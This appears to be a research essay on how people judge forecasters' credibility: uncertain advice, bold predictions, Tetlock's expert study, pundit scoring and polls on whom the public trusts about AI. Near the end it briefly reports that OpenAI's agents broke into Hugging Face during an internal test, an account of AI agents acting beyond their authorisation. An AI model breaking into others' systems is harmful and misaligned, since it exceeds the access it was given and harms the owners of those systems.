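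### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that an honest forecaster who says "70%" need not lose to a rival who says "this will happen", even if confidence persuades. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 people. In most of them, participants predicted that day's basketball or baseball games using good advice drawn from betting markets. The researchers varied two things that earlier work had often combined: whether the adviser sounded unsure ("I am not sure, but...") and whether the advice itself was uncertain ("There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win").

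People marked down advisers who said they were not sure, but not those who gave a range or a percentage or said that one team was "more likely" to win. They rated exact percentages above flat predictions. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes one exception, the word "probably", which people liked less than a flat prediction.

When people had to choose between an adviser who gave flat predictions and one who gave approximate percentages, more than four in five chose the second. This result is reported in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who produces population projections for local councils and had assumed that planners want a single number. The researcher asks whether anyone really prefers "95% certain" to "100% certain", and suggests that a claim of complete certainty may just not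 be credible.

INSEAD Knowledge reports that participants in these studies preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones near 50%. This partly reconciles the studies with Price and Stone's, in which both advisers gave probabilities and students preferred the more extreme ones. An AI forecaster probably loses no credibility by saying "70%" instead of "yes", but it might gain some by saying "90%" when its actual estimate is 70%.

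The findings on ranges are more encouraging for honest forecasters. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies in which 17,615 people forecast sports results, Covid-19 deaths or other people's preferences. Some received only a best guess as advice, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others were also given a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it included a range, though the difference was not always significant. Information about the adviser's past performance did not change this pattern.

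One reason may be that a range shows listeners when their own guess is unreasonable. That could help a forecaster who gives an unusual date for AGI. However, the advice came from a statistical model in ten of the studies and from a person in only two, and the ranges were sensibly sized. A forecaster whose honest range for AGI is as wide as 2028 to 2060 might be less well received.

The reason for the uncertainty may also matter. Lohre (2020) suggests that people may forgive a decision-maker who blames an unpredictable world more readily than one who admits to not knowing enough. Rude (2023) asks whether the same distinction explains why only some studies find that audiences reward overprecision. AI forecasters face both kinds of uncertainty, so they could truthfully emphasize either.

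Listeners also care whether the news is good. Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the tradeoff between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, asked 144 people to imagine owning a small clothing business and choosing between two analysts. When the more confident analyst also predicted higher sales, people leaned towards that analyst, at 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. When the more confident analyst predicted lower sales, the preference fell to 5.3, which was not significantly different from indifference. The analysts were 80% and 76% certain, and a larger gap might have outweighed the bad news. With AI, an investor may welcome an early date for AGI that a translator dreads, and the two could judge the forecaster's competence differently.

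### Judging a probability by one outcome

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, there is only a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) that all ten will happen. When one doesn't happen, people often call that forecast wrong because they take "70%" to mean that the event will happen.

A single failure does count against the forecaster, but not by much. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that forecaster A, who says 70%, or forecaster B, who says 40%, has the right probability. If the event fails, the odds become

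P(failure if B is right) ÷ P(failure if A is right) = 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2

to one in favour of B. Had A said 95%, the odds would be 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12 to one. Calling both forecasts "wrong" throws away that difference. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so it will only ever give each forecaster one such test.

A forecast's wording affects how credible people find the forecaster after an unlikely event occurs. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that people then considered a forecaster more credible if the forecast had been "20%" or "10–30%" than if it had been "unlikely". Before the outcome, the wording had made no significant difference to credibility.

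Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested whether numbers always have this advantage. In their first experiment, 258 American and Canadian adults imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser called a substantial rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants then read that acting on the forecast had left them richer or poorer than they would otherwise have been. They rated the adviser on several questions, including accuracy, blame or credit, and future trust.

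An adviser who had given a number again lost less credibility after an improbable rise than one who had used words. But when the shares did not rise, an adviser who had said "unlikely" was judged more credible than one who had said "20%". At the higher probability the format made no difference, so an adviser who had said "about a 70% chance" was judged no more credible after a failure than one who had said "likely".

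Collins and Mandel attribute this to which outcome a phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like advice not to buy. "Likely", "70%" and even "a 20% chance" draw attention to the event happening. On this account, people judge a forecast by whether it emphasized the outcome that occurred, much as a hit-or-miss tally does, and give less thought to the probability. In a second experiment, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the reverse. Collins and Mandel therefore advise experts to give forecasts as numbers and argue for any recommendation separately.

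The experiments used imaginary investments and a single forecast, so participants could not weigh the outcome against a longer record. The researchers themselves classed a 70% forecast as "inaccurate" if the event did not happen. If the results carry over to AI, Todd's 7% forecast for a solution to a Millennium problem would have hurt his credibility less than the word "unlikely", but it would also have helped his credibility less if no solution had appeared.

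### Why a bold hit can be a bad sign

People get a great deal of credit for foreseeing something that most others missed. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economic forecasters. The survey data cover three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

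Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six in all, had the worst overall accuracy in the survey. This analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the last period because he predicted high inflation when most expected it to be low. According to the *Journal*, he had concluded that people had money to spend after visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

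A made-up example illustrates the mechanism. Inflation surges in ten of 100 quarters. A warning sign comes before eight of the surges but also before 24 ordinary quarters, so a surge follows the sign only 25% of the time. A careful forecaster who has to say yes or no to a surge will always say no. A bold forecaster overreacts to the sign and predicts a surge whenever it appears. A third forecaster has a better sign, which comes before eight surges and only two ordinary quarters.

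| Forecaster | Surges called | Surges missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bold | 8 | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Better informed | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The bold forecaster had the same information as the careful one and made more than twice as many errors, but has eight famous successes. Anyone who looks only at the surges will rank the bold forecaster level with the better-informed forecaster, and will rank someone who predicts a surge every quarter above both. Asking for probabilities would be fairer to the careful forecaster, who could give a surge a 25% chance after the sign and a 3% chance otherwise, for a Brier score of 0.08. The bold forecaster, who would say 100% or 0%, would get a worse score of 0.26.

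How much a correct bold prediction reveals about a forecaster's competence depends on who makes bold predictions. If nine bold forecasters compete with one who is better informed, someone who has just correctly predicted a surge is 90% likely to be one of the nine. Denrell says that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all", which goes further than the model requires. It may be nearly true of inflation, where few forecasters have information that others lack. AI may be different, because if most forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress, as Todd found, an unusually early date could come from a better reading of the trend. Testing this requires counting a forecaster's false alarms, which people overlook when they judge the forecaster by one famous prediction.

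An award can give a forecaster a credential for a lucky hit. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that "forecaster of the year" prizes may go to "a procession of cranks". Luck can also make forecasters more confident. Chicago Booth Review describes research in which people who had guessed random events correctly tended to credit their skill and believed they could help others repeat the success. People who understood probability better were more pessimistic overall, but luck swayed them just as much. A forecaster with one lucky hit may therefore sound surer the next time, and listeners may take that confidence as further evidence of knowledge.

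### When forecasters change their minds

A forecaster who follows the evidence has to revise, but shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. A forecaster at 40% who sees an even chance of moving up to 60% must also see an even chance of moving down to 20%, since 60% and 20% average to 40%. Large revisions aren't in themselves a sign of incompetence, but a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster has been reacting too slowly.

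The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, is an unusually well-documented case. Its scenario *AI 2027* described how AI might reach superintelligence between 2025 and the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. But AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

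The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI itself.

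The group's forecasts moved earlier three times in 2026. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence that the group had been too slow to react. The November revision also depends heavily on one estimate. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that METR's figure for the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions, and that METR called the 80% a guess.

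That report's headline says that a former OpenAI researcher has "changed his story" (改口), the same verb that another Chinese headline used for Hassabis's new AGI date. The article explains the evidence at length, but someone who reads only the headline learns that he reversed himself but not why. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The headline uses the word "experts" alongside an admission of error, so the forecasters seem to have kept that label despite having been wrong.

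Neither press coverage nor the experiments on confidence and outcomes can show whether readers trusted these forecasters less afterwards. In the experiments, advisers gave one forecast per question and never revised it. The results suggest that a revision could lower trust if it looks like a lack of confidence, which people dislike. But it might not if the forecaster explains it confidently, as in "I now put this at 60%, up from 40%, because of new data", since people seem to accept uncertain advice given in a confident way. Listeners who do penalise revision risk penalising accuracy too, because the superforecasters in the US intelligence tournament updated their forecasts far more often than ordinary participants did.

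Forecasters who revise together may also escape blame that a lone reviser would face. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to the METR report, describes many people reconsidering their predicted dates at once, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It also records many sceptics. The agreement among those reconsidering is weaker support for early dates than the number of names suggests, since many of them were reacting to the same report.

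## Are the best-known forecasters more accurate?

The best-known forecasters are probably not more accurate, at least in politics, where the evidence is most detailed. In Tetlock's study of political experts, those most in demand were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. The study does not show that fame makes forecasters much worse or that experts do no better than chance, though popular accounts often report both. Research on sports pundits and stock analysts has also found that audiences reward boldness and fame more than accuracy justifies.

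### How Tetlock scored 284 experts

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts that he collected from the mid-1980s to 2003. The 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). They took part anonymously, so their forecasts may differ from what they would have said on television.

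Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government could lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election, or economic growth could be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The expert rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Most questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

Published accounts give the number of forecasts as about 28,000, about 29,000 or 82,361. Most of the difference probably comes from different ways of counting. If each question had three ratings, 82,361 ratings would amount to about 27,500 questions, or nearly 100 per expert.

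Tetlock graded the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. He also compared them with simple baselines, including a "dart-throwing chimpanzee" that gives every outcome a one-in-three chance and a rule that always predicts more of the same.

### What "no better than chance" leaves out

The table ranks the competitors from most to least accurate. Its sources are Gardner and Tetlock's 2011 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, and the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

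| Forecaster or method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | Better than every expert group |
| "More of the same" rule | Slightly better than the average expert |
| Average expert | Slightly better than equal odds |
| Equal odds (the chimpanzee) | The baseline |
| Berkeley undergraduates | Worse than equal odds |

The experts therefore beat chance, though not by much. They also beat the students by a clear margin, which commentary on the book rarely mentions, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A reader who concludes from the book that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's has misread it. The British politician Michael Gove cited the findings when he argued that voters could disregard experts' warnings about leaving the European Union. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that this was "a somewhat dangerous misreading". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues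 complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

The results give much less support to credentials. Experts forecasting inside their own specialty struggled to outperform experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called dilettantes. Gardner and Tetlock think that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. Beyond that level, they write, the predictive value of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes "is not zero but it is disconcertingly close to zero". In his *New Yorker* review, *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes a similar passage from Tetlock's book, in which Tetlock sees no reason to think that contributors to top journals read emerging situations better than journalists do.

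How far this counts against experts depends on the questions. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock had selected hard ones. A study that leaves out questions specialists find obvious also leaves out many of the questions on which they would beat a layperson. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) also points out that Tetlock's study did not give experts incentives to do their best, whereas the later US intelligence tournament did.

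### A subject where specialists won

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked some experts for forecasts reaching 25 years ahead, which could not all be graded until 2022. In one set, the experts forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and in another, which borders would change. Tetlock counted experts as specialists if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity.

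In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured discrimination by the "area under the curve". On the nuclear questions, this is the chance that a country that later declared a bomb had received a higher probability than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Specialists on nuclear proliferation scored 0.98 on five-year forecasts and 0.97 on 25-year forecasts, while generalists scored 0.93 and 0.89. Specialists' 25-year forecasts for Pakistan, North Korea and India averaged 71–75%, compared with 51–54% for generalists. A government that had acted whenever the specialists' five-year probability reached 30% would have caught 82% of the new nuclear powers, with false alarms for 4% of the other countries.

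Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting border changes. Accuracy on borders also fell more steeply, from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. Building a bomb requires particular technology and a government that wants one, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

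These comparisons are rough because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The researchers say the specialists' win could be due to chance. Some of the generalists' high scores reflect easy questions, such as whether Ireland would build a nuclear bomb. Specialists were also wrong about some of the hard questions. They gave Iran a 52% chance of building a bomb, compared with the generalists' 46%, and Iran had not declared one by 2022.

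### Foxes and hedgehogs

Averaging the experts in Tetlock's main study obscures a difference between two groups. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called people who explain events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who combine many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs could be free-marketeers, socialists or environmentalists, but they tended to call outcomes "certain" or "impossible". Foxes qualified their conclusions more often.

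Gardner and Tetlock report that the experts they call hedgehogs were much less accurate than random guessing, while those they call foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the rule of predicting "more of the same". The two groups differed in their style of thinking, not in political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information.

Foxes also learned more from surprises. Tetlock asked experts how likely an outcome was if their own view was right and how likely it was if a rival view was. Once the outcome was known, he could calculate how far they should move towards the rival view. Collins reports that foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have and hedgehogs about 19%. If an unexpected result should lower an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a fox would drop to about 56% and a hedgehog to about 72%. After a few such surprises, the hedgehog would be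 basing forecasts on a theory that the evidence had largely undermined.

Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs made more of the most far-sighted predictions but were less accurate overall. This fits Denrell and Fang's findings on bold economic forecasters. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on different grounds in a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, arguing that economies are so complicated that a few basic principles are the best guide to policy debates. But principles that help compare two tax plans may be of little use for predicting next year's growth.

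### Is there a penalty for fame?

In Tetlock's research, the fox-hedgehog difference most clearly separated good forecasters from bad ones. His published figures link fame more directly to thinking style and overconfidence than to accuracy. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) overstated the case when it said that Tetlock had found "but one consistent differentiator: fame", and that the most famous experts performed worst.

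According to a passage from the book, reproduced on Pablo Stafforini's website, experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The second correlation is modest, since differences in this style account for roughly 8% of the variation in prominence (0.28 squared).

The implied link between fame and inaccuracy could be even weaker. If, for illustration, the same style had a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy, and fame were related to accuracy only through style, the correlation between fame and inaccuracy would be 0.28 × 0.4, or about 0.11. Knowing which of two experts is more famous would then be very little help in choosing the more accurate one.

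Style may not be the only link between fame and accuracy. Menand quotes Tetlock as finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues "far from the limelight". Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under any proper scoring rule, so it probably made the famous experts somewhat less accurate. But an overconfident forecaster may still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The safest conclusion is that fame was not a sign of accuracy among these experts and may have been a weak sign of inaccuracy.

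### Why the media favour bold forecasters

In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock calls the relation between good judgment and the qualities the media prize in pundits "perversely inverse". He explains the pattern by comparing two experts a television producer could book. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia, while the other describes forces pushing in both directions and concludes that nothing much will change. The first makes better television, even though the second is usually the better forecaster.

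Experts who want attention have a reason to sound surer than they are. Tetlock says that producers invite confident people, and that wanting invitations also makes people more confident. Audiences then reinforce the producers' choices, because confidence persuades listeners who can't check whether it is justified.

In a newspaper article about the book, Tetlock gave figures on the boldest forecasters. "Boomsters", who expected large improvements such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000, gave their optimistic ten-year scenarios an average chance of 65%, but only 15% of them happened. "Doomsters" gave bleak scenarios, such as the break-up of Canada, an average chance of 70%, and 12% happened. If each group had given every scenario its average probability, the boomsters' Brier score would have been 0.38 and the doomsters' 0.44, both much worse than always saying 50%. Tetlock added that such people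 rarely face consequences for being wrong and that hedgehogs get more hits on Google.

Tetlock thinks the system survives because nobody scores pundits' forecasts. Viewers who value accuracy can't tell that they are giving it up when they switch from a dull fox to an exciting hedgehog, so he has proposed monitoring pundits publicly. The economist Robin Hanson, in another reply to Gardner and Tetlock, doubts that ignorance is the main problem. He argues that most people use forecasts to side with an ideology or to signal authority, not to learn about the future.

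An anecdote in Gardner and Tetlock's essay supports Hanson. During the Second World War, the future Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless, and he warned his superiors. The reply was that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". Knowing the forecasts' record did not stop the general from wanting them. The two explanations could each be true of different people, and Tetlock's study can't show which applies to whom, because it measured experts and not their audiences.

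### Pundits in the 2008 election

Five students at Hamilton College in New York State graded public predictions by columnists and political talk-show guests (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, 2011, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*). They listed 56 people who were widely read columnists or had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday political shows. They then drew 26 of them at random and checked their predictions from September 2007 to December 2008. A correct prediction earned one point, a wrong one lost a point, and a hedge scored nothing. The students divided each person's total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten.

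The scores ran from 8.2 for the economist Paul Krugman, who was right 15 times out of 17, to −8.7 for the columnist Cal Thomas, who was right once out of 15. Six people did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 had records that could easily be due to chance.

Even the clear results are weaker than they look, because the students counted hedges as failures when they compared people with a coin. The television journalist Sam Donaldson was right seven times, wrong nine times and hedged nine times, which put him among the four who did significantly worse than a coin. Without the hedges, he was right on seven of 16, and a coin would do no better about 40% of the time.

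Many of the predictions also depended on the same outcome. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close ally of the Republican candidate John McCain, made 41 predictions and got 27 wrong, partly because he predicted a McCain win in several different ways. Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi scored well because they predicted the opposite result. Commentators who were more liberal were more accurate on average, but the period ended with a large Democratic victory, so the students don't conclude that liberals forecast better in general.

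This study cannot show whether fame predicts accuracy, because everyone in it was famous and the students did not measure degrees of fame. It does show that having a prominent column or appearing regularly on television does not guarantee accuracy. An advanced degree or long experience in journalism made no detectable difference to accuracy either, although more experienced journalists used more extreme language. Krugman, a Nobel Prize winner, had an excellent score, mostly on predictions in his own field, but he is one case, and the students noted that many of the top scorers' predictions were easy.

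The study did not measure audience reactions either. Thomas had a large readership despite his record, but his readers may have wanted a conservative view of the news more than forecasts. Shows invited Graham because he was a senator and an adviser to a candidate. Many people who make predictions in public have an audience for some other reason, and that audience may not think of them as forecasters.

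### Sports followers and stock prices

Sport makes audiences easier to study because games settle predictions within days. In 2013 the economists Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten analysed predictions on Twitter about American baseball and football. Among both professional pundits and amateurs, confident language attracted more followers than accuracy did. Their work is more about how people become popular than whether popular people are accurate. But if confidence attracts more followers than accuracy does, the size of a following is a poor guide to accuracy. People may also follow sports pundits for entertainment, so choosing a confident pundit over an accurate one is less of a mistake for them than it would be for an investor.

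Investors have money at stake and can regularly check analysts' forecasts against company earnings. In 2007 Sarah Bonner, Artur Hugon and Beverly Walther compared how share prices reacted to earnings forecasts by analysts with more and less media coverage. Prices reacted more strongly when the better-known analysts revised their forecasts, even after the researchers allowed for differences in forecasting performance. This is the most direct evidence here that an audience responds to fame beyond accuracy. It also shows that the effect persists even when anyone can grade analysts' past forecasts.

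Investors can have good reason to react strongly to a less accurate forecast, though. Michael Clement and Senyo Tse found in 2003 that investors don't respond to analysts' forecasts as if only accuracy mattered. For instance, investors reacted more to forecasts made early in the year, which tend to be less accurate but bring news sooner. A listener might reasonably prefer an early, rough warning to a precise one that arrives too late to use. Following a famous analyst has no such obvious benefit, unless famous analysts move prices because everyone expects others to listen to them.

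### What carries over to AI forecasters

The media's preference for bold stories probably extends to AI forecasting, because it depends on editors and audiences more than on the subject. AI has boomsters and doomsters, and both make better headlines than someone who expects mixed results. Forecasters known mainly from television or social media have therefore been selected partly for their confidence. A flat claim that AI progress is about to stop can attract as much attention as an early date for AGI.

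Many prominent AI forecasters, such as LeCun and Amodei, became famous for their research or for running a company rather than for bold forecasts, though the media may quote them more often when they are bold. Tetlock found a modest correlation between style and prominence among political experts, but that is no reason to trust a Turing Award winner's forecasts more or less just because the winner is famous.

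Tetlock's advice to expect more of the same is harder to apply to AI than to politics. Political experts gave too much probability to change, according to a summary of his book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. In AI, "more of the same" could mean that systems stay as capable as they are now or that they keep improving at the recent rate, and these two readings give very different forecasts. Todd found underestimates of AI progress, which is the opposite of the political experts' error. A fair test of a famous AI forecaster would compare their forecasts with ones made by extending the recent trend, because a forecaster who is no more accurate than that adds little.

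Specialist knowledge may help with some questions but not others. If Treisman is right about regular causes, AI researchers should have their best chance of beating informed outsiders on technical trends, such as how fast scores on a test will rise. They should have less of an advantage in predicting how governments or labour markets will respond, because the causes there look more like those of border changes. Tetlock's data contain no AI questions, so they can't be used to test this.

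Company leaders also have information that political experts rarely had. Access to classified material did not separate good forecasters from bad ones in Tetlock's study, but an intelligence file on a foreign government differs from test results for a model their own company is about to release. Amodei can also decide what Anthropic builds, so some of his forecasts are partly plans. That could make his forecasts more accurate than outsiders' for the next year but much less informative about 2035.

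The advantage of foxes over hedgehogs is the least certain to carry over to AI forecasting. Tetlock's experts answered questions about dozens of countries, and no single theory could explain them all. If one cause, such as the computing power used to train models, drives most AI progress, a hedgehog with the right big idea could beat a fox who gives equal weight to five weaker ones. If progress depends on many things, including investment, regulation and luck in research, the fox should do better again.

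## Whom do the public and policymakers trust on the future of AI?

In polls, people say they trust scientists on AI more than company leaders or politicians. Legislators hear from researchers, lawyers, executives and former company staff, and committees introduce these witnesses by job title and employer. Scored track records play almost no part in the polls or the hearings, so there is little direct evidence of how much they would sway people judging AI forecasters.

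### What people say in polls

In October 2025 the public relations firm Edelman asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that 53% of Americans trusted scientists or AI researchers, 27% trusted chief executives and 24% trusted government leaders. Results were similar in Britain and Germany. In China the gap was much smaller, with 87% trusting scientists and 83% trusting chief executives.

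Americans trusted friends and family (71%) and "someone like me" (68%) even more. Few of these people can know more about AI than researchers do, but they probably share more of the listener's opinions. When Jaquiery and Yeung's participants were not told the right answers, they also preferred advisers who agreed with them.

In May 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that independent scientists were the most trusted, ahead of the general public (47%), state governments (41%) and Congress (36%). The network released the results on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, though the findings were unfavorable to AI companies.

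The available figures on trust in journalists come from questions broader than the future of AI. Edelman (2024) asked people in 26 countries who tells the truth about new technologies. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 Americans what would make information on any subject seem true to them, such as verification by scientists or the media.

| Question | Scientists | Companies or their leaders | Government | Journalists or media |
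|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells the truth about generative AI? (US, 2025) | 53% | 27% | 24% | Not listed |
| Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? (US, 2026) | 54% | 13% ("a lot" only) | 36% (Congress) | Not listed |
| Who tells the truth about new technologies? (26 countries, 2024) | 74% | 51% | 45% | 47% |
| Whose verification makes information seem true? (US, 2026) | 49% | 13% | 19% | 17% |

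None of these questions is about forecasting. A listener might think that a chief executive isn't fully honest and still believe that he or she knows best what the company will release next year. The ranking also changes with the question. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scores institutions by the share of Americans who say they can be trusted to use AI responsibly minus the share who say they can't. AI companies scored −14, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28.

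Frequent AI users are more likely than the public overall to trust company leaders on AI regulation. When Morning Consult asked whose judgment on the issue people would trust more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% weren't sure. Among people who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress.

People who know little about AI are also more willing to trust companies on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 that included a quiz on what AI can already do (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The lowest scorers trusted company executives and engineers for guidance on AI safety as much as they trusted university researchers. The highest scorers favoured university researchers, but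 26% of them trusted nobody, compared with one in five people in the whole sample.

Supporters of the two main US parties may also give different weight to a scientist's standing. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that opinions about AI were not polarised, but that the parties' supporters differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

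In AP-NORC's poll, 60% of people said they would be very or extremely likely to think information was true if it was "based in data", compared with 49% if scientists had verified it. This offers some hope for scored track records, since a Brier score is data about a forecaster. But people may not act on what they tell a pollster. In the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, most of those who could give up a single lottery ticket to check an adviser's accuracy never did.

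### Whom the news quotes

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey got most of their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Journalists therefore help decide whose forecasts people hear, even though fewer than half of the people Edelman surveyed in 26 countries trusted them on technology.

Journalists' choice of sources has not always matched the public's stated preferences. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined British news coverage of AI in 2018. About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. Much of the coverage was about new products, so many of the industry sources were describing what their company sold rather than forecasting. The study predates ChatGPT, and the mix of sources could be different today.

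### Changing the messenger

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans to test whether the source of a message changes what people believe. Participants read one of four short texts, or none, and then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Two texts described how AI saves energy and two described how much it uses. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet.

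People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive text raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered them by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The source made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, which could easily be chance.

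This is a weak test of credentials, though, because both versions of the news texts reported scientists' findings and so had scientific authority. The texts were also mostly about AI's present energy use, and readers can accept claims about that without judging whether anyone forecasts well.

Scientists may be more persuasive as a group. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI. AI forecasters have no such consensus on when AGI will arrive. If one formed, listeners would still need to know how many experts had reached it independently, for the reason Goldman gave.

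In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberal and conservative Americans turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, which compared the effect of famous names with that of a real event. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

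In August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. The story made future dangers seem plausible to people in both political camps.

Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it can't say exactly how much the story added. The three executives also sell the technology they warn about, and a university scientist might have done better. Still, the result makes sense, because a listener who can't assess Altman's foresight can understand that software broke into another company's systems.

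The July groups also supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An AI forecaster may therefore be able to win people's support for a policy without convincing them of a forecast.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for*, describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. They rated the information's credibility, among other things. Because the experiment also varied how visible the risks were, each of its 12 conditions had only about 53 people, so it could reliably detect only large differences.

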